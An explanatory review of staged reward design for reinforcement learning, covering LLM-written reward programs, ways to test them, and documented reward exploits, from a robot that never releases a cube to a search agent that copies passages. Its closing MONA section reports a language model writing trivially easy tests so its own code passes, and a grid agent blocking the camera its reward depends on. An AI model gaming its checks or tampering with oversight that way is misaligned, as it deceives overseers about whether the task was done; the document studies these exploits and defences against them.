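Staged rewards show the clearest gains on tasks where an action that is right in one part is wrong in another. A humanoid has to hold a box and later let go of it, and a robot opening a drawer has to pull the handle and later keep still, so no single set of reward weights suits the whole task. Stages also seem to help when a team of robots rarely reaches the later part of a task to practise it, as in Lift, where the arms must secure the pot before they can raise it.

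Gate is different, perhaps because the robots mainly have to walk towards and through an opening, and most of what they learn at the start is still useful at the end. Pushing a box to a mark is similar. For such single-step tasks, the evidence mostly shows that simpler methods already work. He and colleagues did not try their staged reward on pushing or sliding an object, because they saw no separate stages in those tasks. A test on a difficult single-step task would be more informative than one where every method is already close to 100%.

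The share of each gain that comes from the stages varies widely. In InterEvolve, the stages probably account for most of the 42-point gap, although they also made the programs easier to repair. The stripped expert rewards may have failed partly because they lacked bonuses and used weights chosen for the staged version. CRAFT's lead on Seesaw and Lift required both the curriculum and the repairs. Stages can't explain PRM4RL's lead, because its main rivals had them too.

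CRAFT and PRM4RL used GPT-4o, and Text2Reward used a 2023 version of GPT-4. A stronger model might write a much better single reward and close part of the gap. InterEvolve is evidence that the gap would not disappear, since it used a 2026 model and let that model revise its single-stage programs over several rounds. But its controller doesn't learn. For an agent that learns from scratch, the benefit of stages over an equally well-tuned single reward from a current model could be much smaller than 42 points.

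## Are staged rewards harder to get wrong?

Success rates measure how well an agent does under a finished reward, not how likely a language model is to get the reward right on the first attempt or how easily someone can find a mistake in it.

Stages could make mistakes in a reward easier to avoid and to find. A formula for grasping only has to deal with grasping, so there are fewer interactions between terms to account for. A completion condition is either true or false, so a person or a program can check it on a few known states without training an agent. And when a robot fails, the stage where it stopped suggests where to look for the mistake. But a staged reward has more parts than a single reward, and any of them can be wrong.

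### CRAFT's pot-lifting repair

In CRAFT's curriculum for lifting a pot with two arms, one stage was to raise the pot by 5 cm, half the height required in the final task. The reward for this stage included one term for the pot's height and one for keeping it level. The policy still failed after a first round of repair. The explanation from the judge, o4-mini, was that the pot had never reached 5 cm.

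As Choi and colleagues describe, o4-mini then received a learning curve for each reward term and concluded that the lifting term was too weak compared with the balance term. On its advice, GPT-4o raised the weight on lifting from 80 to 200, cut the weight on balance from 2 to 1, and stopped squaring the pot's height. With the new reward, the robots lifted the pot to the required height.

Squaring the height probably caused more of the problem than the weights did. If the balance term is its weight times a score that equals 1 for a level pot, the old reward gave 2 points for a level pot and 80 × 0.05² = 0.2 points for lifting it 5 cm. The new reward gives 1 point for a level pot and 200 × 0.05 = 10 points for the same lift. Lifting therefore counts 100 times as much relative to balance. Dropping the square accounts for a factor of 20, the new lifting weight for 2.5, and the new balance weight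 for 2. The old reward was even worse near the table, where the first centimetre of lifting earned 0.008 points and an untouched pot already earned 2 for being level.

The stage helped by setting an intermediate height that the judge could check. But the diagnosis came from the separate curves for each term, which a single reward can also have. Eureka gives GPT-4 similar statistics for single rewards, and CRAFT's repairs also worked on the whole Gate task without a curriculum.

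A robot can fail at one stage because of a mistake in the reward for an earlier one. If the arms learn to approach the handles at a bad angle, the failure may appear only when they try to lift. CRAFT would then keep rewriting the lifting reward, because it never returns to an earlier stage. Repairs can also interfere with each other. InterEvolve's success rate dipped between its second and third rounds of revision, and Xu and colleagues explain that fixing one success criterion can briefly break another.

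### How errors add up

Suppose a task has five stages and a language model gets the reward for each one right with probability 0.95. If the errors are independent, it gets all five right with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. So splitting the work helps only if the smaller problems are much easier. A model that gets a single reward for the whole task right half the time would have to get each of the five stages right about 87% of the time to do as well.

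Testing each stage makes it more likely that all five are correct. Suppose each draft of a stage has a 95% chance of being correct, a test accepts every correct stage and rejects nine out of ten faulty ones, and the model rewrites each stage until the test accepts it. An accepted stage is then correct with probability 0.95/(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1), or 99.5%, and all five are correct 97% of the time. If the test rejects only half of the faulty stages, the chance that all five are correct falls to 88%.

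A developer could instead test the whole program and have the model rewrite all five stages after a failure. The table compares the two approaches, again with a test that rejects nine in ten faulty drafts.

| | Each stage right 95% of the time | Each stage right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All five right, no test | 77% | 17% |
| All five right, one test for the whole program | 97% | 67% |
| All five right, one test per stage | 97% | 81% |
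| Average number of stages written, one test for the whole program | 6.3 | 19.9 |
| Average number of stages written, one test per stage | 5.2 | 6.8 |

The choice of approach matters little if the model rarely makes mistakes. Testing each stage is much better when drafts are often wrong, because the developer has to redo only one stage after a failure instead of five.

Real errors are often not independent. If the function that detects a grasp is faulty, every stage that uses it is wrong. This concentrates the mistakes in fewer programs, so more than 77% of untested programs would be correct. But if the same model writes the reward and the tests, it may make the same mistake in both.

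Testing each stage alone also misses the hand-overs between stages. Five stages have four hand-overs, and if each hand-over works with probability 0.95, the program works only 81% of the time even when all five stages are perfect.

Each stage also adds its own tunable constants. InterEvolve's two-stage program for putting a box on a table has seven: six weights and the distance at which the first stage ends. These constants may suit only the object used to tune them. When Xu and colleagues ran their eight finished programs unchanged on three other box-like objects, the average success rate fell from 86.5% to between 36% and 59%. The success rate for pushing a box to a mark fell from 100% to 0% on all three. After the researchers adapted the programs by hand, the averages rose to between 79% and 89%. The researchers didn't run this test with single rewards, which might transfer just as badly.

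*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) avoids stages and derives a weighted sum from a person's stated objectives. To guard against reward hacking, it does not reward intermediate behaviour. Its reward has no completion conditions to get wrong, but it also lacks conditions that switch terms on and off when the task requires it.

### Testing a reward before training

Checking that the code runs is a weak test of a reward function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a Eureka run in which a language model wrote eight reward functions for a button-pressing task, and all eight passed this check. After equal amounts of training, the best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never succeeded.

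A better test is to score recorded attempts. CARD, which revises rewards using the agent's recorded behaviour, stores attempts from earlier rounds and trains an agent on a new reward only if that reward scores the successful attempts above the failed ones. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a similar measure, which compares how a reward function and a person rank sets of attempts.

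Staged rewards allow a more detailed version of this test, because progress should rise throughout a successful attempt. Replaying one successful attempt would have exposed all three mistakes in PRM4RL's published sample program, because each makes progress stall or fall.

Comparing a generated reward with an expert's is less useful, because a reward can differ a lot from the expert's and work just as well. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured the distance between generated rewards and the ones supplied with each environment, ignoring differences due to potential-based shaping. In each of two groups of tasks, this distance had almost no correlation with how well the trained policies performed (−0.08 and 0.08).

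Completion conditions need tests for both false positives and false negatives. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) notes that in rewards for coding agents, false positives reinforce wrong behaviour and false negatives penalise correct behaviour. A tester could check that a grasp condition passes when the gripper holds a cube, and fails when the cube is between open fingers or the gripper is pushing it.

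A tester may not think of every case. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to find ones it handles wrongly. The paper studied programs that check maths answers, tool calls and code during language model training. Realistic bugs made these checkers accept whole groups of wrong answers, and optimisation found those answers. The paper also suggests comparing stricter and more permissive versions of a checker. For an "object is placed" condition, a developer could run versions with 2 cm and 5 cm tolerances on the same recordings and look at the cases where they disagree.

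### ARM-FM's 1,000 machines

Creus Castanver and colleagues tested how often language models write correct reward machines. For each of 1,000 tasks from XLand-MiniGrid, open models of several sizes from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families wrote a reward machine, labelling code and instructions. Another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, judged whether the results were correct.

Larger models did better. Qwen3-32B, for example, was much more likely than smaller models to get the whole specification right. Mistral-Small was better at writing a valid machine than at writing correct labelling code. A machine with the right states in the right order is useless if the labelling code doesn't detect the events that connect them. GPT-4 had a similar problem in Text2Reward when it listed sensible stages in the comments and wrote a plain sum underneath.

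The judge is the weak point of this test. It was a language model reading another model's code, and the researchers report no human check of its scores. It hadn't written any of the machines, but it belongs to the same family as Qwen3-32B, so it may miss some of the same errors or favor that model's style.

A lenient judge also makes weak models look better than they are. Suppose one model gets 60% of its machines right and another gets 80%. A judge that accepts 95% of correct machines and 30% of faulty ones would score them at 69% and 82%. The order is still right, but the scores are too high and the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 13. The finding that larger models do better is therefore more reliable than the scores, as long as the judge's error rates are the same for all models.

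XLand-MiniGrid defines its tasks by formal rules, so a more exact test is possible. In one task, the agent has to put a blue pyramid next to a purple square, which creates a red circle, and then move the circle to a green goal. A program could play through a correct solution and check that the machine reaches its final state, then repeat the solution without one of the steps and check that the machine doesn't reach that state. Running this test on even a sample of the 1,000 tasks would show how often the judge is wrong.

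A logically correct machine can also train agents badly. Two of the three corrections that people made to ARM-FM's other machines dealt with intermediate rewards, not missing cases. A judge that looks for logical errors could easily accept machines with poorly chosen intermediate rewards.

### Can people spot the mistakes?

Creus Castanver and colleagues describe their generated machines as interpretable and easy to modify, yet they overlooked a grasp-and-drop loop that earns net reward in their Meta-World machine. The mistake is easy to find by adding up three numbers, but someone still has to do that check.

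There is better evidence on how well people review formal rules. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check rules for a robot team playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were written in temporal logic, a notation for what must happen always, eventually or within a certain time. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the rules would win the game, some of those plans could lose, or no plan could satisfy the rules. Reviewing a completion condition is much the same, because the reviewer has to decide whether everything that satisfies it really counts as finishing the stage.

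Participants were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing among the three answers. They tended to approve the rules whether or not the rules were sound. When the rules allowed a losing plan, participants were wrong more often than right. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Participants who knew formal logic did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident.

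Siu and colleagues showed some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees, and found that the format made no significant difference to accuracy. They also reviewed 25 papers that called such rules interpretable and found that none had tested this on people other than the authors.

*Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied how people with some training in a related logic misunderstand it. According to Siu and colleagues, the participants were good at translating formulas into English but made many mistakes when translating English into formulas. It might therefore make sense for a language model to write the formula and a person to review it, but a reviewer who understands a rule can still miss the behaviour it allows.

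A programmer may find a short condition in reward code, such as "the cube is within 2 cm of the goal", much easier to judge than temporal logic. But a reviewer needs more than the code. For instance, whether an agent prefers to wait beside a cube also depends on the discount factor and on when the episode ends. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* found that only one of ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, rules for ending an episode and length of a time step.

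None of these studies compares people reviewing staged and single rewards for the same task. The closest study of people writing rewards is *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018). Its participants designed rewards for five small grid worlds, either one world at a time or all together, and the researchers measured how long they took and how good the results were. The experiment divided the work by environment, not by stage, but the same design would work for stages, with one group writing a staged reward for a task and another writing a single reward.

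### Easier to repair, but not more often right

The argument that stages make a reward easier to inspect rests mostly on checks that programs can run, such as checking the rewards around a loop or the progress along a recorded attempt. Some evidence also suggests that repairs improve staged rewards. Across three tasks, 11 of 15 runs with CRAFT's repairs ended with a policy that succeeded at least sometimes, compared with 5 of 15 for CurricuLLM, which had similar prompts and stages but no repairs.

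In the same figures, two thirds of the first-draft curricula produced nothing that worked without repair. InterEvolve's first drafts also failed in most attempts, even though the prompt asked for stages and the drafts were tuned automatically.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* added 30 design choices to existing methods for writing rewards, one at a time, and measured the effect on nine tasks. One choice was to include a list of subtasks in the prompt, and it was not among the four that clearly helped. This result doesn't support the idea that dividing up a task makes the reward right more often. It is only indirect evidence, though, because a model can read a list of subtasks and still write a single reward. Some of the tasks, such as making a simulated swimmer move forward, also have no obvious stages.

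### A success check that the author can't change

Drafts, tests and reviewers can all be wrong, so whether the robot has done the task should be judged independently of the staged reward. A program with a faulty completion condition gives a high score to the behaviour it wrongly accepts. Even correct programs can't be ranked by their own scores, since each uses its own scale.

Before the search begins, InterEvolve uses a language-model parser to turn the request and the scene into a fixed list of measurable success criteria. DeepSeek, which writes the reward programs, can read the criteria but can't change them, so it can't make a task easier by relaxing the definition of success.

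One criterion requires the object to end within 0.3 m of its target, and another requires the robot's hands to end more than 0.35 m from the object. A robot that carries a box to the right place but keeps holding it fails the second criterion. A reward program without a stage for letting go could still give this robot its highest score.

An attempt counts as a success only if it meets all the criteria. Partial credit would be misleading because a robot that stands still meets 49% of the criteria on average, for example by staying upright, but completes none of the tasks.

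DeepSeek can read the criteria, so it can still write a program that only just meets them. Hiding them would prevent this, but DeepSeek would then no longer get feedback on which criterion had failed. Xu and colleagues run the final test from 64 starting positions that were not used in the search. This guards against programs that work only from familiar positions, but not against a badly chosen criterion. A language model helps to write the criteria, so they need checking too, and a person can do this once per task instead of once per reward program.

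*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that using task success to compare candidate rewards was one of the four choices that clearly helped. It also shows that a separate success check needs the right measurements. Two of its authors watched videos of robots and rated how well they had completed their tasks. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's scores on Meta-World, but only 0.36 on tasks such as scratching a patient's itch and 0.26 on humanoid tasks. Contact force and walking speed are hard to judge by eye. A vision-language model had also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, which the researchers noticed only when they watched the clips themselves. For tasks like these, the success check should read forces and speeds from the simulator or from sensors on the robot.

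## How do agents exploit staged rewards, and what stops them?

In most documented exploits of staged rewards, the agent stays in a stage that keeps giving reward, repeats an event that gives reward every time, or meets a completion condition without doing the work that condition is meant to verify. A separate success check shows that a robot has failed at its task, but not how the reward led to the failure.

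The same failure can come from a loophole or a learning trap. In a loophole, failing the task earns more reward than completing it, so a better learner fails more reliably. In a learning trap, completing the task would earn more, but the agent never practises the last part enough to find that out. Fixing a loophole requires changing what the agent can earn, while fixing a trap may only require making the next stage easier to reach.

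### The robot that held on to the cube

The first Stack Cube robot that Xie and colleagues trained put cube A on cube B but never let go. GPT-4's first reward program gives up to 1 point per step for being near cube A, 1 for grasping it, and up to 1 for bringing it to the right place, so holding cube A on cube B gives about 3 points per step. When the gripper opens, the grasp and placement terms disappear, leaving only about 1 point per step until the cube comes to rest, when success gives 5.

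Whether holding on to the cube is a loophole depends on what the simulator does when the task succeeds. Suppose the cube takes two steps to settle and the discount factor is 0.95.

| Behaviour | Episode continues after success | Episode ends at success |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the cube forever | 3/(1 − 0.95) = 60 | 60 |
| Let go | 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² × 100 ≈ 92 | 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² × 5 ≈ 6.5 |

The 100 is the value of receiving 5 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.85, which Xie and colleagues used with their other learning algorithm, holding on is worth 20, while letting go is worth about 5.5 if the episode ends at success and about 26 if it continues. So holding on is a loophole if the episode ends at success. If it continues, letting go is worth more, but the agent may get stuck holding on before it learns this.

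Xie and colleagues do not state which rule applied, but GPT-4's first revision of the program is a strong clue. This table shows the approximate reward per step when cube A is on top of cube B.

| State of cube A | First program | First revision |
|---|---|---|
| Held, still moving | 3 | 0 |
| Held, at rest | 3 | 5 |
| Released, still moving | 1 | at least 1 |
| Released, at rest | 5 | 10 |

The revision raised the reward for holding a resting cube, so holding it forever became worth 100. If episodes had ended at success, letting go would have been worth less than 20, and the robot would have had even more reason to hold on. Instead, it began to let go in some attempts. Episodes therefore almost certainly continued after success, which means that letting go was already the better choice under the original program and the robot was in a learning trap.

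The robot missed it because an unskilled release earns less on average than holding on. Suppose a failed release knocks the cube down, and the robot needs ten steps at about 1 point each to get back to holding it in place. A failed release is then worth about 44 points, compared with 60 for holding on and 92 for a successful release. Letting go is worthwhile only if more than one release in three succeeds. A robot that has hardly ever opened its gripper over a stack is probably below that rate, so it learns to hold on and gets even less practice at letting go.

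Larger rewards for success barely change this. With the revised amounts for a cube at rest, the robot would still need to succeed in about 28% of its releases. Cutting the reward for holding a moving cube from 3 to 0 probably mattered more. A robot that is exploring rarely keeps its hand perfectly still, and when the cube is moving in its grip, opening the fingers now raises the reward immediately.

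After the first revision, the person watching the videos reported that the robot succeeded only sometimes and asked for a denser reward. GPT-4 then added, among other things, a point per step for keeping hold of the cube until it was in place. Over the two revisions, the success rate across three sampled programs written with an example rose from zero to almost 100%. Training was also faster with the later programs, but each revision needed another training run and another human judgement of the result.

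If the simulator ends the episode at success, subtracting 5, the highest possible score, from the reward at every step closes the loophole. Holding the cube then gives −2 per step, for a discounted total of −40. Letting go gives −4 for each of the two steps while the cube settles and 0 afterwards, for a discounted total of −7.8 whether or not the episode continues. The agent now has a reason to finish, because finishing stops the negative rewards. But ending the episode any other way stops them too, so the change is dangerous if dropping the cube on the floor also ends the episode. The change also doesn't fix a learning trap, because the gap between holding on and letting go is still 32 points in an episode that continues.

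### Rewarding progress at every step

The Stack Cube program rewards the robot for where it is, so an agent that stands still keeps collecting reward. PRM4RL avoids this by rewarding changes in progress. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this difference matters by giving agents the progress function's value, rather than its change, as the reward at each step. The agents still received the stage names.

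The agents' success rate rose at first and then fell, while their reward kept rising. This pattern distinguishes a loophole from a trap. The Stack Cube robot's success rate stayed at zero, as it would for any skill the robot hadn't learned. These agents had started to complete the task, then switched to behaviour that earned more reward but completed the task less often. Zhang and colleagues explain that some failed attempts received a high reward.

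In the three-stage example program from earlier, progress runs from 0 to 3. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that stays just short of the goal, at 2.9, collects a discounted total of 2.9/(1 − 0.99) = 290. If the episode continues after success, finishing raises this to only about 300, apart from any bonus for success. If the episode ends on success, the agent loses nearly all of that reward by finishing.

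With potential-based shaping, by contrast, an agent that waits at a potential of 2.9 receives 0.99 × 2.9 − 2.9 = −0.029 at every step. The discounted sum of these losses over an infinite horizon is −2.9, which cancels the credit for reaching that point. The agent therefore gains nothing by getting close and waiting, as the shaping theorem implies.

Mistakes in the progress function also do more damage when the agent receives progress directly as its reward. If GPT-4o's code wrongly assigns a progress of 2.8 to a gripper pressed against the table, an agent can collect 2.8 at every step by staying there. With potential-based shaping, the agent gets a one-time reward when it arrives and loses it by leaving or waiting.

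In Zhang and colleagues' ablation, agents with the potential-based reward learned more stably and reached higher success rates, so there was no trade-off with learning speed. However, potential-based shaping wouldn't necessarily have taught the Stack Cube robot to let go of the cube. Shaping doesn't change which policy is best, and the robot had failed to find that policy. If holding the cube in place has a higher potential than having just released it, the robot still loses reward when it opens its fingers. The designer would have to make the release its own stage, with a higher potential than holding the cube.

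### In and out of the goal zone

An agent can still exploit a reward for change if the program counts changes in only one direction. In an old boat-racing game, an agent circled to hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. A learner on a simulated bicycle rode in circles because it gained reward for approaching its goal and lost none for riding away.

A more recent example has two clear stages. Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *OVRL-v2*, trained an agent to find the place in a simulated house where a given photo was taken. The agent can move forward 25 cm, turn by 30 degrees, or stop. They began with a reward function from earlier work that has these parts:

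- 5 points for stopping within 1 m of the goal, and 5 more for facing it at that moment;
- the reduction in distance to the goal since the last step;
- the reduction in the angle between the agent's heading and the goal, in radians, but only within 1 m of the goal;
- a penalty of 0.01 per step.

The third part is a stage reward because it starts when the agent enters the zone and trains it to face the goal, but it stops when the agent leaves. The agent learned to enter the zone facing away from the goal, turn towards it for reward, and leave. It then turned back around outside, where turning carried no penalty, and went in again. Each half-turn earns π points, or about 3.14, so as few as four visits could earn more than the 10 points for finishing properly. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, long enough for dozens of visits.

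Yadav and colleagues fixed this by defining the angle everywhere. It is the real angle inside the zone and always π, the worst possible value, outside the zone. The agent still gains reward by turning towards the goal. When it leaves the zone, the angle jumps back to π and the agent loses everything it gained there, so the total for a round trip is zero.

The formula leaves out the discount factor, so the shaping theorem doesn't strictly apply. If the agent collects the gain ten steps before the loss and γ is 0.99, it keeps about 10% of the gain after discounting. The penalty per step reduces this remainder, and in the experiment the agent stopped circling.

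With the original reward function, the reward earned in training rose sharply after about 300 million steps while the success rate collapsed. Yadav and colleagues report 76.5% success with the original function and 82.0% with the corrected one. These figures come from the best version of each agent in regular tests during training, so they leave out the worst of the collapse and understate the difference. A score that also penalises detours rose from 44.1% to 58.7% with the corrected function.

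A weaker agent hardly showed the problem. With a smaller image network trained from scratch, the success rate was 60.6% under the original reward and 59.9% under the corrected one, although the corrected reward still led to more direct routes. Yadav and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers missed the loophole because it appears only with enough training. A staged reward that worked for one agent may therefore fail when a stronger agent trains on it.

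### Rewarding each stage once

The other way to stop repetition is to record which stages the agent has completed and reward each one only once. This also removes the incentive to wait in a stage, although the agent may still take a longer route to collect more rewards, as in Zhai and colleagues' mazes. The method needs only a reliable test for each stage, rather than a potential that is accurate everywhere.

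One-time rewards make it harder to learn from mistakes within an attempt, which is probably why they failed in the earlier behaviour-tree experiment. A robot that grasps the cube five times in one attempt gets one useful signal about grasping instead of five. With potential-based shaping, it gets a signal every time, because it loses the credit for the grasp when it drops the cube and regains that credit when it grasps the cube again.

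The policy also needs the record of completed stages as input, for the same reason that it needs the state of a reward machine.

VLLR's reward for exceeding the previous highest progress is a graded version of the same method and has the same weakness after a drop. One-time rewards therefore work best for events the agent can't undo, such as eating a pellet in Pac-Man. A grasp can fail at any moment, so it is usually better to take the reward back when the agent loses its hold.

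### A brick turned upside down

Neither remedy helps if the agent has found a way to pass the test for a stage without doing what the stage is meant to reward. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov et al., 2017) describes an early case. A simulated robot hand was supposed to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another, and the reward measured lifting by the height of the brick's bottom face. The robot flipped the brick over, which raised the bottom face without lifting the brick off the table.

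Rewarding this stage only once would just have made the robot flip the brick once. Given a correct success reward, potential-based shaping would have kept the reward for flipping from changing the best policy for the whole task. But the robot would still have earned its first reward for the wrong movement, and might have spent a long time practising it.

The direct remedy is to measure something that only the intended action can change. The cubes in Xie and colleagues' tasks are 4 cm wide. Flipping one raises its original bottom face by 4 cm but leaves the height of its centre unchanged. Tipping it onto an edge raises the centre by about 0.8 cm, and balancing it on a corner raises it by about 1.5 cm. Requiring the centre to rise by 2 cm therefore rules out all three, but a 0.5 cm threshold would still allow tipping and balancing.

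A cube wedged against the side of a box could still pass the 2 cm test, so a careful designer would also check for a grasp. Each extra requirement makes an exploit harder, but it also makes the stage harder to complete by chance. If the gripper raises the cube in one random attempt out of 100 and holds it properly in one of ten such cases, the stricter test increases the average wait for the first reward from about 100 attempts to about 1,000. A requirement can also rule out a good solution, as when GPT-4's program required the robot to grasp a faucet handle it could have pushed.

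If a vision-language model decides whether a stage is complete, the designer can't list what that decision depends on, and the agent can learn to reach states that the model wrongly classifies as complete.

### Rewarding a step only when the task succeeds

A designer who can't make every intermediate test reliable can make the rewards for passing those tests depend on the final result. Most of the evidence for this comes from language models that use tools, where the stages are steps such as searching for information and answering a question.

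*OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to judge which of two long answers is better. The model can search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature before it decides. It receives 1 point for a correct judgement and, only if the judgement is correct, 0.5 more for choosing the right search tool.

Hu and colleagues also tried two alternatives. A model rewarded only for correct judgements mostly answered without searching, and its accuracy dropped. A model that received the tool reward regardless of its judgement searched far too much, because it was rewarded for a stage that no longer contributed to the task.

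The calculation below shows what the condition changes, assuming that a model is right half the time when it guesses and 90% of the time when it reads what it finds.

| Behaviour | Average reward with the condition | Average reward without it |
|---|---|---|
| Guess without searching | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Search, ignore the results and guess | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Search and use the results | 1.35 | 1.40 |

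Even with the condition, a pointless search earns a little extra reward, because half of the guesses after it are right. But the condition cuts that extra reward from 0.50 to 0.25 and raises the extra reward for using the results from 0.40 to 0.60. Hu and colleagues found no significant difference when they doubled the weight of the tool reward and kept the condition.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar problem in more detail. The agent was a small language model that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. Its reward was the sum of several terms. One measured how closely the words of its answer matched the correct answer, another measured how much of the answer appeared in the passages it had found, and others penalized many searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands.

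By step 1,000 of training, the agent's score had risen to about 0.50, but the share of questions it answered exactly right had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. It was making about one search per question, and its answers matched the retrieved passages about 88% of the time. A phrase copied from a passage passes that test whether or not it answers the question. Verma warns that many early tests in the project used only about 36 questions per dataset, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. Still, a rising score with falling accuracy is a sign of a loophole, as it was in PRM4RL and the navigation agent.

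Verma thought that changing the weights would only have moved the problem, because the agent could still have earned reward from some combination of the easier terms without a right answer. The solution was to multiply all the other terms by a factor that depends on how closely the answer matches the correct one. The factor is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for a half match and 0.73 for a full match. It rises gradually so that a nearly correct answer still gets some credit for good searching. Verma reports that this stopped the exploit and that a run without the factor performed worse.

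The formula also multiplies the penalties, so a wrong answer after 20 searches receives the same reward as a wrong answer after one. An agent that can't yet answer a question has no reason to stop searching, so penalties for waste are better left outside the condition.

### When the agent almost never succeeds

Making every intermediate reward conditional on success brings back the problem that stages were meant to solve. In the earlier example, a robot had a 1 in 100 chance of completing each of three stages, and rewarding each stage cut the wait from about a million attempts to about 300. If those rewards count only when the whole task succeeds, the robot again needs about a million attempts to earn its first one.

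Hu and colleagues avoided this because their model chose between two answers, so even its guesses were right about half the time. Their training algorithm compares five attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. All five attempts fail in about 3% of groups when the success rate is 50%, but in about 95% of groups when it is 1%. Every attempt in such a group scores zero, so the algorithm reinforces none of them, even if some were more promising than others.

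Verma raises this difficulty in advice on training agents for web tasks, such as filling in and submitting a form. If each filled field earns a reward, an agent may keep filling fields and never submit the form. If the fields count only after a successful submission, an agent that never submits learns nothing about filling them in. Verma recommends three groups of rewards with different conditions:

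- Penalties for invalid commands, unsafe actions and loops apply in every attempt.
- Rewards for progress depend on the actual state of the page, for instance that a field contains the correct value, and don't require the whole task to succeed.
- Rewards for efficiency, such as using few steps, count only after success or confirmed progress.

The condition on the last group can start gradual and become strict once the agent succeeds regularly. This advice comes from experience with other agents, and Verma does not report testing it on web tasks.

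The division matches the failures in this section. A click on a field, like the height of a brick's bottom face, is weak evidence of progress, while a correct value in the field is part of the goal. Efficiency rewards are safe to delay because an agent first has to learn to do the task. Progress rewards need one more safeguard, because an agent that earns a point each time a field becomes correct can earn more by clearing the field and filling it in again. Rewarding the change in the number of correct fields, with a penalty when the number falls, prevents this, just as the corrected angle did for the navigation agent.

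### Optimising one step at a time

Conditions on the final result don't help when the agent can influence how the result is judged. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied this with a language model that solves programming problems in two steps. The model first writes test cases and gets a reward if they are valid and correct. It then writes the program and gets a reward if the program passes those tests.

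With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. For example, if every test has the same correct output, a program that always returns that output passes them all. The tests then meet the condition for the first stage, and the program meets the condition for the second. The measured reward was high, but the programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. In another experiment, in a small grid world, an agent learned to block the camera that its reward depended on so it could score twice instead of once.

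These exploits need at least two steps that work together. Easy tests bring no extra reward in the first step, so the model writes them only because they lead to more reward in the second. MONA removes this incentive by updating each step using only that step's reward, which is the same as setting the discount factor to 0. In place of later rewards, an overseer (a person or another model) estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, and the agent receives this estimate as part of its reward. The overseer must make the estimate before seeing the outcome, because Farquhar and colleagues found that the exploits can return if the estimate depends on it.

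In the programming experiment, which used ten training runs per method, models trained with MONA appeared to do worse on the measured reward but did much better on the thorough tests. Even noisy estimates from the overseer could work well.

Under this method, with a discount factor of 0, the robot in the Stack Cube program compares 3 points for holding the cube with 1 point for having just let go, and ignores the 5 points for success because they come later. It will open its fingers only if the overseer's approval of that action is worth more than 2 points. The robot also needs enough approval to take any other step that lowers its immediate reward but helps later, such as a slower grasp that makes placing easier. Potential-based shaping can't replace this approval, because with γ = 0 the formula γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) reduces to −Φ(s), which doesn't depend on the robot's next action.

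An agent trained this way therefore plans only as well as its overseer can. It has no incentive to learn harmful strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, but it won't learn good ones either. MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step. If flipping a brick in one movement satisfies the test for lifting, the robot gets its reward immediately. The agent also has a reason to choose actions that only look useful to the overseer.

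Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for agents whose plans are too complex for people to check. They did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, because they considered the risks from those systems limited. A robot arm that stacks cubes is simple enough to check, since a person watching a video can notice within seconds that it hasn't let go of a cube.
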